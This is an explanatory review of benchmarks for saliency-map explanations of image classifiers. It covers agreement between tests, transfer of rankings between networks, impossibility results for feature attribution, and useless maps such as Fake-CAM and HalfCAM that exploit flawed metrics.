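LATEC covers ordinary images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (shapes described by points in space), with three data sets and three networks for each. The image networks are ResNet50 and EfficientNet, which are convolutional, and DeiT, a vision transformer. Klein and colleagues ran 14 post-hoc methods on all three networks and three attention-based methods on DeiT alone: last-layer attention, rollout, and Chefer and colleagues' method. They scored the maps with 11 tests of faithfulness, six of robustness and three of complexity.

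For images, this gives 14 + 14 + 17 = 45 pairings of method and network. With three data sets and 20 tests, that makes 2,700 combinations. The scans add another 2,700, and the point clouds add 2,160 because the team left out three methods there. The total is 7,560 combinations, each with scores for only 50 inputs.

LATEC takes the median of each set of 50 scores, averages the medians over data sets and networks, and ranks the methods separately for each test. It recommends GradientSHAP, which it calls Expected Gradients, as a first choice. On images, the method's average rank out of 17 was 5.9 for faithfulness and 4.2 for robustness. The 5.9 is weak for a recommended method and reflects how much the tests disagree. LATEC also has no random map for comparison, so its ranks cannot show whether a method beats chance.

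### When do tests agree better than chance?

Klein and colleagues measured agreement one method at a time, by checking whether different tests gave the method similar ranks. Suppose four tests rank five methods, three of which are listed here:

| Method | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average rank | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
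| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

B and C have the same average rank, but the tests agree only about C. If a test assigned ranks from 1 to $n$ at random, their variance would be

$$\frac{n^2 - 1}{12}$$

which is 2 for five methods. A and C are below this value and B is above it. The team used Levene's test to decide whether a difference like this is statistically significant. It replaces each rank with its distance from the method's average and checks whether these distances are smaller than random ranks would produce. The average distance is 0.5 for A, 2 for B and 1.2 for random ranks.

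The team ran this test for every image data set and network, with a 10% significance threshold. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the tests agreed significantly better than chance. DeepLIFT is the method from the medical survey that is related to layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 33 | 100 | 27 |
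| Gradient × input | 22 | 0 | 100 | 26 |
| Score-CAM | 11 | 22 | 100 | 28 |
| DeepLIFT | 22 | 0 | 100 | 26 |
| GradientSHAP | 100 | 33 | 100 | 77 |
| KernelSHAP | 78 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Average of all 17 | 44 | 40 | 100 | 51 |

Klein and colleagues report agreement in only about 27% of cases for the first four methods. Even this figure is inflated by the complexity tests, which always agreed and supply about 15 of the 27 points. The faithfulness tests agreed for Score-CAM in one case in nine (11%), about what a 10% threshold would produce by chance. But a test based on 11 ranks or fewer can easily miss moderate agreement, so the low percentages do not prove that the ranks are random.

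High agreement among tests does not mean that a method is good. The tests agreed about KernelSHAP mostly because they ranked it near the bottom, with an average faithfulness rank of 14.3. The team's settings may explain the low ranking. KernelSHAP fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of an image, and the paper lists 10 copies per image, which is very few for estimating the importance of nearly 200 squares.

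Tests can also agree without being valid. The three complexity tests all ranked Grad-CAM and attention maps as more complex than maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, although Klein and colleagues thought the first two looked more focused. All three tests treat each pixel separately, so a bright square of 100 pixels gets the same score as 100 bright pixels scattered over the image. The team therefore advises caution with these results and recommends new measures or user studies.

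### Attention maps split the tests

The faithfulness tests disagreed most about attention-based methods. These are some of the ranks those methods received among the 17 tested on images. IROF is a deletion test that removes whole segments of the image. Faithfulness correlation is explained below.

| Method | ROAD | Insertion | Deletion | IROF | Faithfulness correlation | Standard deviation, all 11 tests |
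|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 1 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 16 | 6.0 |
| Rollout | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 17 | 5.2 |
| Last-layer attention | 6 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 15 | 4.7 |

Random ranks from 1 to 17 have a standard deviation of 4.9. The ranks of two of the three methods vary more than this because they are near the top on some tests and near the bottom on others. A team would recommend Chefer and colleagues' method if it used only ROAD and reject it if it used only IROF.

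Part of the spread may come from how Klein and colleagues combined the scores. They scored the attention-based methods on the transformer alone but averaged the other methods' scores over three networks. As in the embryo study, differences between networks could therefore look like differences between maps. They also ranked the methods on the transformer alone, which is fairer. GradientSHAP had the best average rank for faithfulness, Chefer and colleagues' method came second, rollout fourth and last-layer attention eighth, and Grad-CAM tied for ninth. Attention maps thus did reasonably well against post-hoc methods on the same network, though the average rank hides the same kind of disagreement.

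Some of the tests were also poorly suited to the data. Sufficiency, for example, checks whether images with similar maps have the same predicted label. The team acknowledges that a sample of 50 ImageNet photographs drawn from 1,000 classes will almost never contain enough images with the same label. Sufficiency still counted as one of the 11 tests, and all three attention-based methods ranked 14th or lower on it.

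Another cause is that some tests resemble particular methods. The region perturbation test, for instance, removes patches of the image much as occlusion covers them. Occlusion ranked third in that test but 15th in deletion, which removes small batches of pixels.

Changing the fill can also make a large difference to the pooled ranks. ROAD is essentially deletion with a fill that disguises the removed region, yet the rank correlation between the two is −0.18. Deletion and insertion agree much better than in the embryo study, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

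### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues used fewer tests and more varied networks. They ran 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformer variants, using photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact outlines of the objects. The transformers include ViT-B/16, an ordinary vision transformer; Swin-B, which compares patches only within small windows; and two EfficientViT models, which use linear attention, a form that omits softmax and needs less computation.

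The table gives the pointing-game score for the box around the object and the energy-based score for its exact outline.

| Method | Box: ResNet-50 | Box: ViT-B/16 | Box: Swin-B | Box: EfficientViT-B2 | Energy: ResNet-50 | Energy: ViT-B/16 | Energy: Swin-B | Energy: EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
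| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM's box score was 0.98 on ResNet-50 but only 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, below the score for random points. EfficientViT still has a 7-by-7 grid of features for Grad-CAM to use, but its attention mixes information from the whole image into every cell. In 20 images, feature strength varied about half as much across the grid as in Swin-B. Grad-CAM still produced a sharp peak, but often in the wrong place.

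The energy scores are lower, even where Grad-CAM works. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM gets a perfect box score but places only 51% of its importance on the object. The highest energy score for any method and network was 60%, though the team computed this score for only six of the 13 methods.

The team could run rollout on only one of the eight networks, ViT-B/16. There it had the lowest Max-Sensitivity of all 13 methods (0.090), but its box score of 0.64 was close to chance and its map was almost flat. In LATEC's pooled ranking, rollout came 11th of 17 on Max-Sensitivity.

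The paper reports using 1,000 images for its scores, but some may come from fewer. On MobileViT and the two EfficientViT models, all 33 box scores except Grad-CAM's 0.55 are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 images. With 50 images, a score of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04, enough to change many of the ranks on these networks. Grad-CAM also fails on EfficientViT when measured by the energy scores, so that result does not depend on the box scores.

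### A faithfulness test that could not separate the methods

One of the team's two faithfulness tests was faithfulness correlation. It repeatedly fills a random set of pixels $S$ and compares the total importance of those pixels with the resulting drop in the class score:

$$\mathrm{FC} = \mathrm{corr}_S\left(\sum_{i \in S} M_i,\; f(x) - f(x_S)\right)$$

Here $M_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$ and $x_S$ is the image with the pixels in $S$ filled. For each image, the team used 20 random sets of 224 pixels. The average correlations for all methods and networks were close to zero, between −0.072 and 0.085.

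The team ranked 11 of the methods on each network and used the Friedman test to check whether the methods' average ranks differed more than chance would explain. For faithfulness correlation, the p-value was 0.57, so the test gave no evidence that any method was better than another.

The settings probably explain much of this. Filling 224 scattered pixels, less than half a percent of the image, barely affects the class score. The scores for individual images had a median standard deviation of 0.234, close to the $1/\sqrt{19} \approx 0.23$ expected for a correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, so the score for one image is almost pure chance. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings and suggest trying others.

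LATEC includes the same test with sets of the same size, but uses 100 sets per image. It converts all scores to ranks, so a tiny difference between two methods counts as much as a large one.

### Do rankings carry over to other networks?

Both teams compared rankings from different networks. For $n$ methods, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. Nishankar and colleagues averaged it over all pairs of networks and got 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. This figure is for the box score only, and LATEC has no test of location.

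Their Friedman results make it possible to calculate the same average for the other tests. With $k$ methods, $N$ networks and a Friedman statistic of $\chi^2$, the average correlation is

$$\bar\rho = \frac{\chi^2/(k-1) - 1}{N-1}$$

For the box score, $\chi^2$ is 34.6, so the average is (34.6/10 − 1)/7 = 0.35, which matches the paper. The next table adds the other tests and correlations calculated from LATEC's separate image rankings for convolutional networks and the transformer. The last column leaves out Grad-CAM and its variants, and for LATEC it also leaves out layer-wise relevance propagation.

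| Benchmark and test | All methods | Without the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| LATEC, 11 faithfulness tests pooled | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| LATEC, 6 robustness tests pooled | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 2026, box score | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 2026, Max-Sensitivity | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2026, faithfulness estimate | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 2026, faithfulness correlation | −0.02 | 0.01 |

The benchmarks hardly disagree on robustness, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38. Klein and colleagues emphasise that most methods keep their ranks, with Grad-CAM, its variants and layer-wise relevance propagation as exceptions. Those exceptions are four of the 14 methods they could compare, and they include one of the most popular. The team also had to use different rules for layer-wise relevance propagation on the transformer, which may explain why that method's rank changed.

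The choice of networks explains much of the low correlation for the box score. The correlation rises from 0.35 to 0.63 without the two EfficientViT models, to 0.60 without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, and to about 0.67 without any of these. The effects overlap because Grad-CAM fails mainly on EfficientViT. LATEC could not have found this failure because its image networks include no linear attention.

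Faithfulness is where the benchmarks really conflict, with 0.72 in LATEC against 0.18 and −0.02 in the 2026 study. LATEC's figure comes from average ranks over 11 tests, while each 2026 figure comes from one test. Averaging removes errors that differ from test to test. If each test's ranking combines a part that is the same on every network with an independent error, and a single test's rankings correlate at $r$, then averaging $m$ equally good tests gives a correlation of

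$$r_m = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.18$ and $m = 11$, the result is 0.71, almost the same as LATEC's 0.72. The close match is partly luck, since the 11 tests are neither independent nor equally good, but it shows that averaging alone could explain the gap. Readers can expect LATEC's average over many tests to carry over fairly well to a similar network, but they can't expect the same of a single faithfulness test.

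The two benchmarks also combine scores from individual images differently. LATEC uses medians, while the main results of the 2026 study are means, which a few extreme images can dominate. In a separate check on 100 images, Grad-CAM++ on the smaller EfficientViT had a median Max-Sensitivity of 0.71 but a mean of 276, because of a single image.

### Which result is typical?

Other studies mostly support the conclusion that rankings change with the setting. Duan and colleagues built the Meta-Rank benchmark from eight post-hoc methods, six convolutional networks and four data sets, with a total of 26 test cases across both orders of removal. LATEC's 0.72 would be below their threshold of 0.8 for strong agreement.

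Strong agreement appeared in only two of 18 comparisons between networks, five of 18 between data sets, and none of the nine between the two orders of removal. Rankings can therefore change a great deal even without a transformer in the comparison. They were much more stable across different stages of one network's training.

Meta-Rank responds to the disagreement by pooling results, as Klein and colleagues did. It calculates the share $P$ of the 26 cases in which one method beats another, and chooses scores so that the difference between the two methods' scores equals $\log\big(P/(1-P)\big)$. Gradient × input came first with 2.32 and Integrated Gradients second with 2.07. A difference of 0.25 means winning about 56% of cases, so the leaderboard helps little in choosing between these two for a particular network.

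Gevaert and colleagues also found that results, including those of the randomisation check, varied considerably across eight data sets. They recommend rerunning the tests for each use instead of relying on a published ranking. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) go further in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*. They conclude that existing tests do not compare saliency maps fairly or meaningfully, partly because each test has its own hidden assumptions.

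In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues evaluated 14 of the tests by applying them to nine saliency methods and three dummy maps: random noise, an edge filter and a blurred spot in the centre of the image. The dummies contain no information about the classifier, so a faithfulness test that ranks one highly has a problem. They report that the dummies revealed limitations in the tests and that changing the fill significantly affected the scores.

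They also used Kendall's tau to look for tests that duplicate each other. On ImageNet, two complexity tests had a tau of 0.97 for ResNet-50 and 1.0 for VGG-16. This helps explain the perfect agreement on complexity in LATEC, which includes the same two tests. Max-Sensitivity and a version of it that averages the changes had a tau of 0.91 for ResNet-50 and 1.0 for VGG-16.

LATEC is therefore typical in finding that tests often disagree, but less typical in finding that rankings carry over. Rankings carry over most reliably when they are averaged over many tests and the networks are of familiar kinds.

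### What Quantus fixes and what it leaves open

Both benchmarks relied on Quantus, the software library of tests. Quantus gives researchers shared code for each test, so two teams that run Max-Sensitivity use the same formula. It also groups the tests by property and supplies default settings. This removes differences caused by separate programming, but the user still has to make choices that can change a ranking:

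- **The fill.** Stassin and colleagues compared four of the library's options: black, white and two kinds of random value.
- **The number and size of changes.** The default for faithfulness correlation is 100 random sets per image, but Nishankar and colleagues used 20 to save time.
- **The treatment of negative scores.** Nishankar and colleagues dropped the minus signs, while Klein and colleagues kept only positive importance. A pixel that counts strongly against the label therefore ranks near the top in one benchmark and near the bottom in the other.
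- **The version of the method.** Grad-CAM's average Max-Sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main experiment but 0.27 in a second implementation on 100 images. With 0.27 in the main table, Grad-CAM would have ranked third of 13 instead of ninth.

Klein and colleagues changed a test's settings for a data set if the methods' scores were too similar. They did this before ranking any methods, so they couldn't favour a particular one. But a bad test can also give methods clearly different scores.

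Psychologists check that a questionnaire gives consistent results before they rely on it, and some researchers have applied the same kind of check to tests of saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found that these tests can be unreliable and inconsistent for individual images. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Loercher (2024) proposed new tests and a reliability check based on the same ideas.

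MetaQuantus, a companion to Quantus, automates the kind of reliability check that Hedström and colleagues applied to their revised randomisation checks. Its overall result is the average of four scores between 0 and 1. Two measure whether a test's scores and its ranking of the methods stay similar after minor changes. The other two measure whether the scores clearly differ after disruptive changes, and whether the original maps score better than the disrupted ones.

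MetaQuantus needs no ground truth, so researchers can use it with any classifier. Without ground truth, however, they cannot use it to confirm that a test measures faithfulness. A test could respond correctly to both kinds of change and still score a map of the hull above a map of the water for the classifier that relies on the water.

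## Why no test has become the standard

A test can give stable results and still measure the wrong thing. The tests in use differ in what counts as a correct map, and each can give a useless map a good score.

| Test | What counts as correct | Main assumption | A useless map that can score well | Can it rank attention and post-hoc maps together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | The class probability changes early | The fill only removes evidence | Speckles that disrupt the classifier | Yes, on one attention model |
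| ROAR | A retrained network loses accuracy | The new network uses the same evidence as the old one | A randomly placed block | Yes, but it measures label information in the data |
| Average drop | The class score survives when the map dims the image | Dimming hides only what the map leaves unmarked | The same high value almost everywhere | Yes, on one attention model |
| Weight randomisation | The map changes when the weights change | The randomised network relies on other regions | Noise generated from the weights | Partly, since randomising the output layer leaves attention maps unchanged |
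| Max-Sensitivity | The map survives tiny changes to the image | The model's evidence stays the same too | One fixed map for every image | Yes, on a common scale |
| Pointing game and overlap | The map marks the outlined object | The classifier uses the object | An object outline drawn without the classifier | Yes, but it measures plausibility |
| DiFull | Disconnected photographs get no importance | The altered network behaves like a normal one | A random spot in the connected photograph | No, since ordinary attention maps are class-agnostic |
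| FunnyBirds, known parts | The map marks parts that identify the species | The network uses those parts | Parts that the network ignores | Yes, on one attention model |
| Prediction by people | People predict the classifier's labels | Good predictions come from understanding | A map that always marks the background, for a classifier that uses it | Yes, but usually with different classifiers |

Running several tests would catch some of these maps, such as the fixed map, which fails weight randomisation. Someone would still have to decide how much each test counts, and Klein and colleagues found that even tests of the same property often rank a method differently.

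### Why a husky, or why not a shih-tzu?

No test has become the standard partly because researchers mean different things by an interpretable model. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites Zachary Lipton's 2018 argument that people often invoke interpretability without specifying its purpose, so methods pursue different and sometimes conflicting goals. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed separating three kinds of evaluation: tests without people, simplified tasks for ordinary people, and real tasks for experts. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, most tests of saliency methods still involve no people, and tests with experts remain rare even though they are often the most relevant to real decisions.

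Elisha and colleagues add that a request to explain a label can mean several different questions, such as "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" or, for a whole group of classes, "Why dog?" A map that is correct for one question can be wrong for another.

Suppose the fur in a photograph adds 3 to the scores for both "husky" and "shih-tzu", while the blue eyes add 2 and the snow adds 1 to the "husky" score only. For the question "Why husky?", a faithful map should rank the fur first. For "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", it should rank the features by how much they add to the difference between the two scores. The eyes add 2, the snow 1 and the fur 0, so the fur should rank last.

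Even in an ordinary deletion test, the choice of output can unintentionally change which of these questions is tested. If the test records the class score for "husky", removing the fur has the largest effect. If it records the softmax probability and the classifier has only these two classes, removing the fur has no effect, because it changes both scores equally and the probability depends only on their difference. With 1,000 classes, the effect falls somewhere in between.

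Elisha and colleagues propose four deletion tests, one for each of these questions:

- one class against another
- one class against the rest of its group
- a whole group
- one group against another

The groups come from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Each saliency method was also adapted to the question, for instance by computing gradients of the difference between two class scores. The results are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Lower scores are better for ordinary deletion, and higher scores are better for the other tests. Iterated Integrated Attributions extends Integrated Gradients to several layers of the network.

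| Method | Ordinary deletion | Class against class | Class against its group | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 11.41 | 25.07 | 5.38 | 46.17 |
| Score-CAM | 14.59 | 22.10 | 4.40 | 41.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.73 | 22.64 | 4.52 | 42.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18.45 | 13.48 | 2.68 | 27.64 |
| GradientSHAP | 20.29 | 15.91 | 3.32 | 33.16 |

The new tests change the ranking only slightly. Grad-CAM overtakes Score-CAM, which it trailed by very little, and GradientSHAP overtakes Integrated Gradients. The other eight of the ten pairs keep their order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.6. The fourth test, group against group, gives the same ranking as the other new tests. The paper gives no ordinary deletion scores for transformers, so we can't tell whether the new tests would change the ranking of attention-based methods.

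Three of the four researchers had also helped develop the winning method. When that method came only third on an older test of contrastive maps, they took this as a sign that the older test may be faulty, because the result did not fit the method's strong performance elsewhere. That reasoning is circular if the tests are supposed to show which method is best.

Their class-against-class test also has a weakness. Let $A$ be the predicted class and $B$ the runner-up. The test removes the pixels that supposedly favour $B$ over $A$ and averages the remaining gap between their probabilities:

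$$\mathrm{CCS} = \mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the image with the top-ranked fraction $\alpha$ of its pixels removed. If the probabilities start at 0.8 and 0.1, the gap is 0.7 before any pixels are removed. If a map ranks empty sky highest, removing only sky leaves the gap at about 0.7, so the map gets a good score without finding any evidence for $B$. The other three tests avoid this because they measure changes from the original probabilities.

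### What an importance score cannot tell you

A saliency method may be unable to answer even a precise question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a class of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The paper considers someone who wants to use a pixel's importance score to learn how the model would respond if that pixel changed, for example whether the class score would rise or fall if the pixel became brighter.

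The theorem has four conditions:

- **The method is complete.** Its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for the baseline.
- **The method is linear.** If a model adds up separate functions of each pixel, each pixel gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.
- **The baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood in question.** A black baseline normally does, because black is far from the pixel's actual value.
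- **The class of possible models is rich enough.** It must contain models that behave in any chosen way near the image and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

The user has to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second kind, and specificity is the probability of recognising the first, each for the least favourable model of its kind. For any rule that uses only the importance scores,

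$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and so does as well as the theorem allows.

A model with one pixel shows why. The pixel's value is 1 and the baseline is 0. Because there is only one pixel, completeness requires its importance to be $f(1) - f(0)$. The table lists the outputs of three such models at four pixel values, and the outputs are linear between those values.

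| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Importance | Effect of a slightly brighter pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Second | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | Output falls |
| Third | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | Output rises |

The first two models have the same importance score but respond in opposite ways. If a user who sees a score of 1 answers "rises" with probability $p$, the answer is right with probability $p$ for the first model and $1 - p$ for the second. These add up to 1, the limit in the theorem. The first and third models behave identically between 0.9 and 1.1 but have different scores. The third model's score is zero even though its output depends on the pixel. The general proof uses the same kind of change to the model, made far from the image, to give the importance score whatever value is needed. Linearity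 extends the argument to images with many pixels.

None of the three importance scores is incorrect, since each is exactly what a complete method promises. They just don't answer the user's question.

Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether importance scores for real networks are as unhelpful as the theorem allows. They trained ten networks on each of three image collections, MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, and changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range. They tested whether the scores could predict both which direction of change raised the output and whether a pixel affected it more than most pixels did. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as random guessing. So did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. But one pixel barely affects most image classifiers, so predicting its effect is much harder than finding an important region.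 The experiments did not test groups of pixels, which the theorem covers.

The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM, RISE or attention maps, because their scores do not generally add up to the required difference, but this does not make them reliable. It concerns the worst case in a rich class of models, so a method may still work for a particular network, and most methods do work for linear models. The plain gradient can answer the question perfectly if the change is small enough. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first and third models and −1 for the second.

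There is also a direct way to find out what happens when a pixel changes, which is to change it and run the model again. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the pixel, and the user wants to know whether changing the pixel by up to $\delta$ can change the output by $\varepsilon$ or more. With $n$ random changes, Bilodeau and colleagues' procedure never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is at least

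$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels and reaches roughly 20,000 for a watermark of ten pixels, according to the paper. Editing the watermark out of the horse photograph took far fewer runs because the researchers already knew which change to try.

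The theorem limits what users can infer from the scores of complete and linear methods such as Integrated Gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it too loosely, as a proof that no method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable. Because of the theorem, no test result could guarantee that a complete and linear method answers this kind of question for every neural network, though a test could still show that it works for one network and one kind of change.

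*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate negative result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also reports a positive result for methods that score groups of features together, which suggests that some of the limits come from giving each pixel its own score.

### Fake-CAM and other nearly blank maps

A standard test would also have to still work when people try to score well on it. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built a deliberately useless map, Fake-CAM, to show how easily some tests fail. It is 1 everywhere except in the top left corner, where it is 0.

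Multiplying an image by Fake-CAM changes only the corner, so the average drop is almost zero. Average increase, which the embryo study called increase in confidence, counts every image whose score rises, even slightly. Changing the corner is about as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so the score rises for nearly half the images. The table gives results for VGG-16 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, in percent.

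| Map | Average drop (low is better) | Average increase (high) | Deletion (low) | Insertion (high) | ADCC (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 | 53.52 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 | 81.66 |

Fake-CAM had the best average drop on all six networks in the study. The paper says it also had the best average increase on all six, but in the paper's figures Score-CAM is ahead on two. Fake-CAM's flaws show clearly under deletion but less clearly under insertion, where it scores far above Grad-CAM on VGG-16.

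The last column is Poppi and colleagues' remedy. ADCC combines average drop (AD) with two other measures. Complexity is the average value of the map. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map, which the same method computes after the first map has dimmed the image. ADCC is a harmonic mean, so one very bad component pulls the whole score down:

$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1 - \mathrm{AD}}\right)^{-1}$$

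Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is close to zero. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) showed that another almost uniform map, HalfCAM, can still score well on ADCC. HalfCAM has a value of 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Its complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is 1 because the map never changes. The two other pixels are needed because the correlation of a perfectly uniform map is undefined. Applying HalfCAM to an image only darkens it, and classifiers often still recognise the darker copy, so the average drop can be small. If the average drop is 0.1, ADCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73, which is within the range of 0.70 to 0.77 that Poppi and colleagues reported for real methods on ResNet-18. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's measured scores were comparable to those of real methods.

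ADCC can also give a low score to a faithful map. Suppose a boat classifier uses all the water in a photograph, and the water fills 80% of the image. A map that marks exactly the water has a complexity of 0.8, so even with perfect coherency and no drop, its ADCC is 3 / (1 + 5 + 1) = 0.43, well below what HalfCAM would score.

Domeniconi and colleagues created a new score, ARCC, by replacing average drop with a version of ROAD that compares removing the most important pixels first with removing the least important first. HalfCAM scores low on ARCC because nearly all of its pixels are tied, so the two orders have similar effects. On artificial pictures of shapes against crowded backgrounds, ARCC agreed with the known location of the evidence better than any other measure they tried. But they had deliberately included very small shapes, and ARCC's penalty for large maps does little harm when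 the evidence is small. On FunnyBirds, ARCC did as well as ROAD alone. In the example of the water, ARCC also can't exceed 0.43.

Not all researchers have acted on these criticisms. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues stopped reporting average drop and average increase after another team identified a flaw in both. *JAFAR* (2025) still used both measures along with ADCC, and *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation* (2025) called ADCC, combined with computation time, "a reliable overall metric".

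A team that can choose a test's settings can game the test without faking a map. In the example with four patches, it could report the result for the black fill if it preferred map 1, or for the blur if it preferred map 2. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) automates this choice, using optimisation to find small changes to a test's settings that improve one method's score or alter a comparison of several methods. In its experiments on faithfulness tests, such changes could alter the outcome completely. The paper proposes a ranking procedure, Mean Resilience Rank, that is less sensitive to them.

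*BEE* (2024) adjusts the map instead of the test. It learns, separately for each test, which baselines produce the best score. The paper discloses this, and a better baseline may well give a better map. But one prediction can then have one map tuned for deletion and another tuned for insertion, and the user can't tell from the scores which one to believe.

### Laws, formal standards and a checklist

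An official body could settle these choices, as others have done for crash tests, but the main documents on explainability are more general and are not meant to set a fill, a metric or a pass mark for image explanations. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. It also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. Neither provision names a test for heat maps. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification, describes approaches to explainability for people with different needs. IEEE 7001, a standard from 2021, defines levels of transparency in autonomous systems for groups such as users and accident investigators.

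Researchers have tried to establish which tests deserve to be the standard. Benjamin Fresz, Lena Loercher and Marco Huber applied a reliability check modelled on psychological testing to a family of measures that use mosaics of four photographs. Two of the photographs show the class that the saliency map is meant to explain, so the map should assign positive importance to those two and negative importance to the others.

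For example, suppose a map places 6 units of positive importance on the right photographs, and 2 units of positive and 3 units of negative importance on the wrong ones. Its precision is 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75, and its specificity is 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6. Unlike DiFull, the mosaics leave all the photographs connected to the class score, so the correct answer depends on the assumption that most of the evidence for a class is in photographs of that class.

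The reliability check ranks the saliency methods on each mosaic and uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the rankings agree across mosaics. The precision measure was fairly reliable for ResNet50, with an alpha of 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all ImageNet classes. It was less reliable for VGG11, where no alpha reached 0.6. The measures also ranked the methods differently, so choosing a reliable measure doesn't settle which method is best.

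One of the methods, B-cos, is a type of network that produces its own maps. It did well on precision, but its specificity was close to zero because it assigns hardly any negative importance. The researchers add that B-cos has different weights and activation functions from the networks that the post-hoc methods explained, which makes direct comparison doubtful. The embryo study had the same difficulty.

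Loercher and her co-authors acknowledge that a method could get a perfect score on their measures by marking a single pixel, without providing any useful information. They also write that "the entire framework remains shaky" because no level of checking has a ground truth.

A more modest goal is for researchers to report what they did in a uniform way. In July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposed a ten-item checklist:

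- **The question:** the model and the output being explained, what counts as a feature and how the map is displayed, and the baseline.
- **The method:** how it represents missing features, its path or sampling plan, the mathematical properties it satisfies, and its approximation error and random seeds.
- **The evidence:** a randomisation check, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known ways in which the method could fail.

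When two maps disagree, the survey also suggests first checking that both explain the same output with the same kind of feature, then comparing their baselines and treatment of missing features, and then estimating the approximation error. Researchers should report a real disagreement only if all of these match. An ordinary attention map and a Grad-CAM map would fail the first check, because the attention map doesn't explain any particular class score.

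The checklist would make it easier to spot a comparison that depends on a convenient baseline. A team could still choose a favourable test, because the checklist allows infidelity, ROAR, deletion or insertion as the measure of faithfulness. It is presented as a proposal, not as an approved standard. Its own completed example, for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50, gives an insertion score of 0.74 without stating which fill the insertion test started from.
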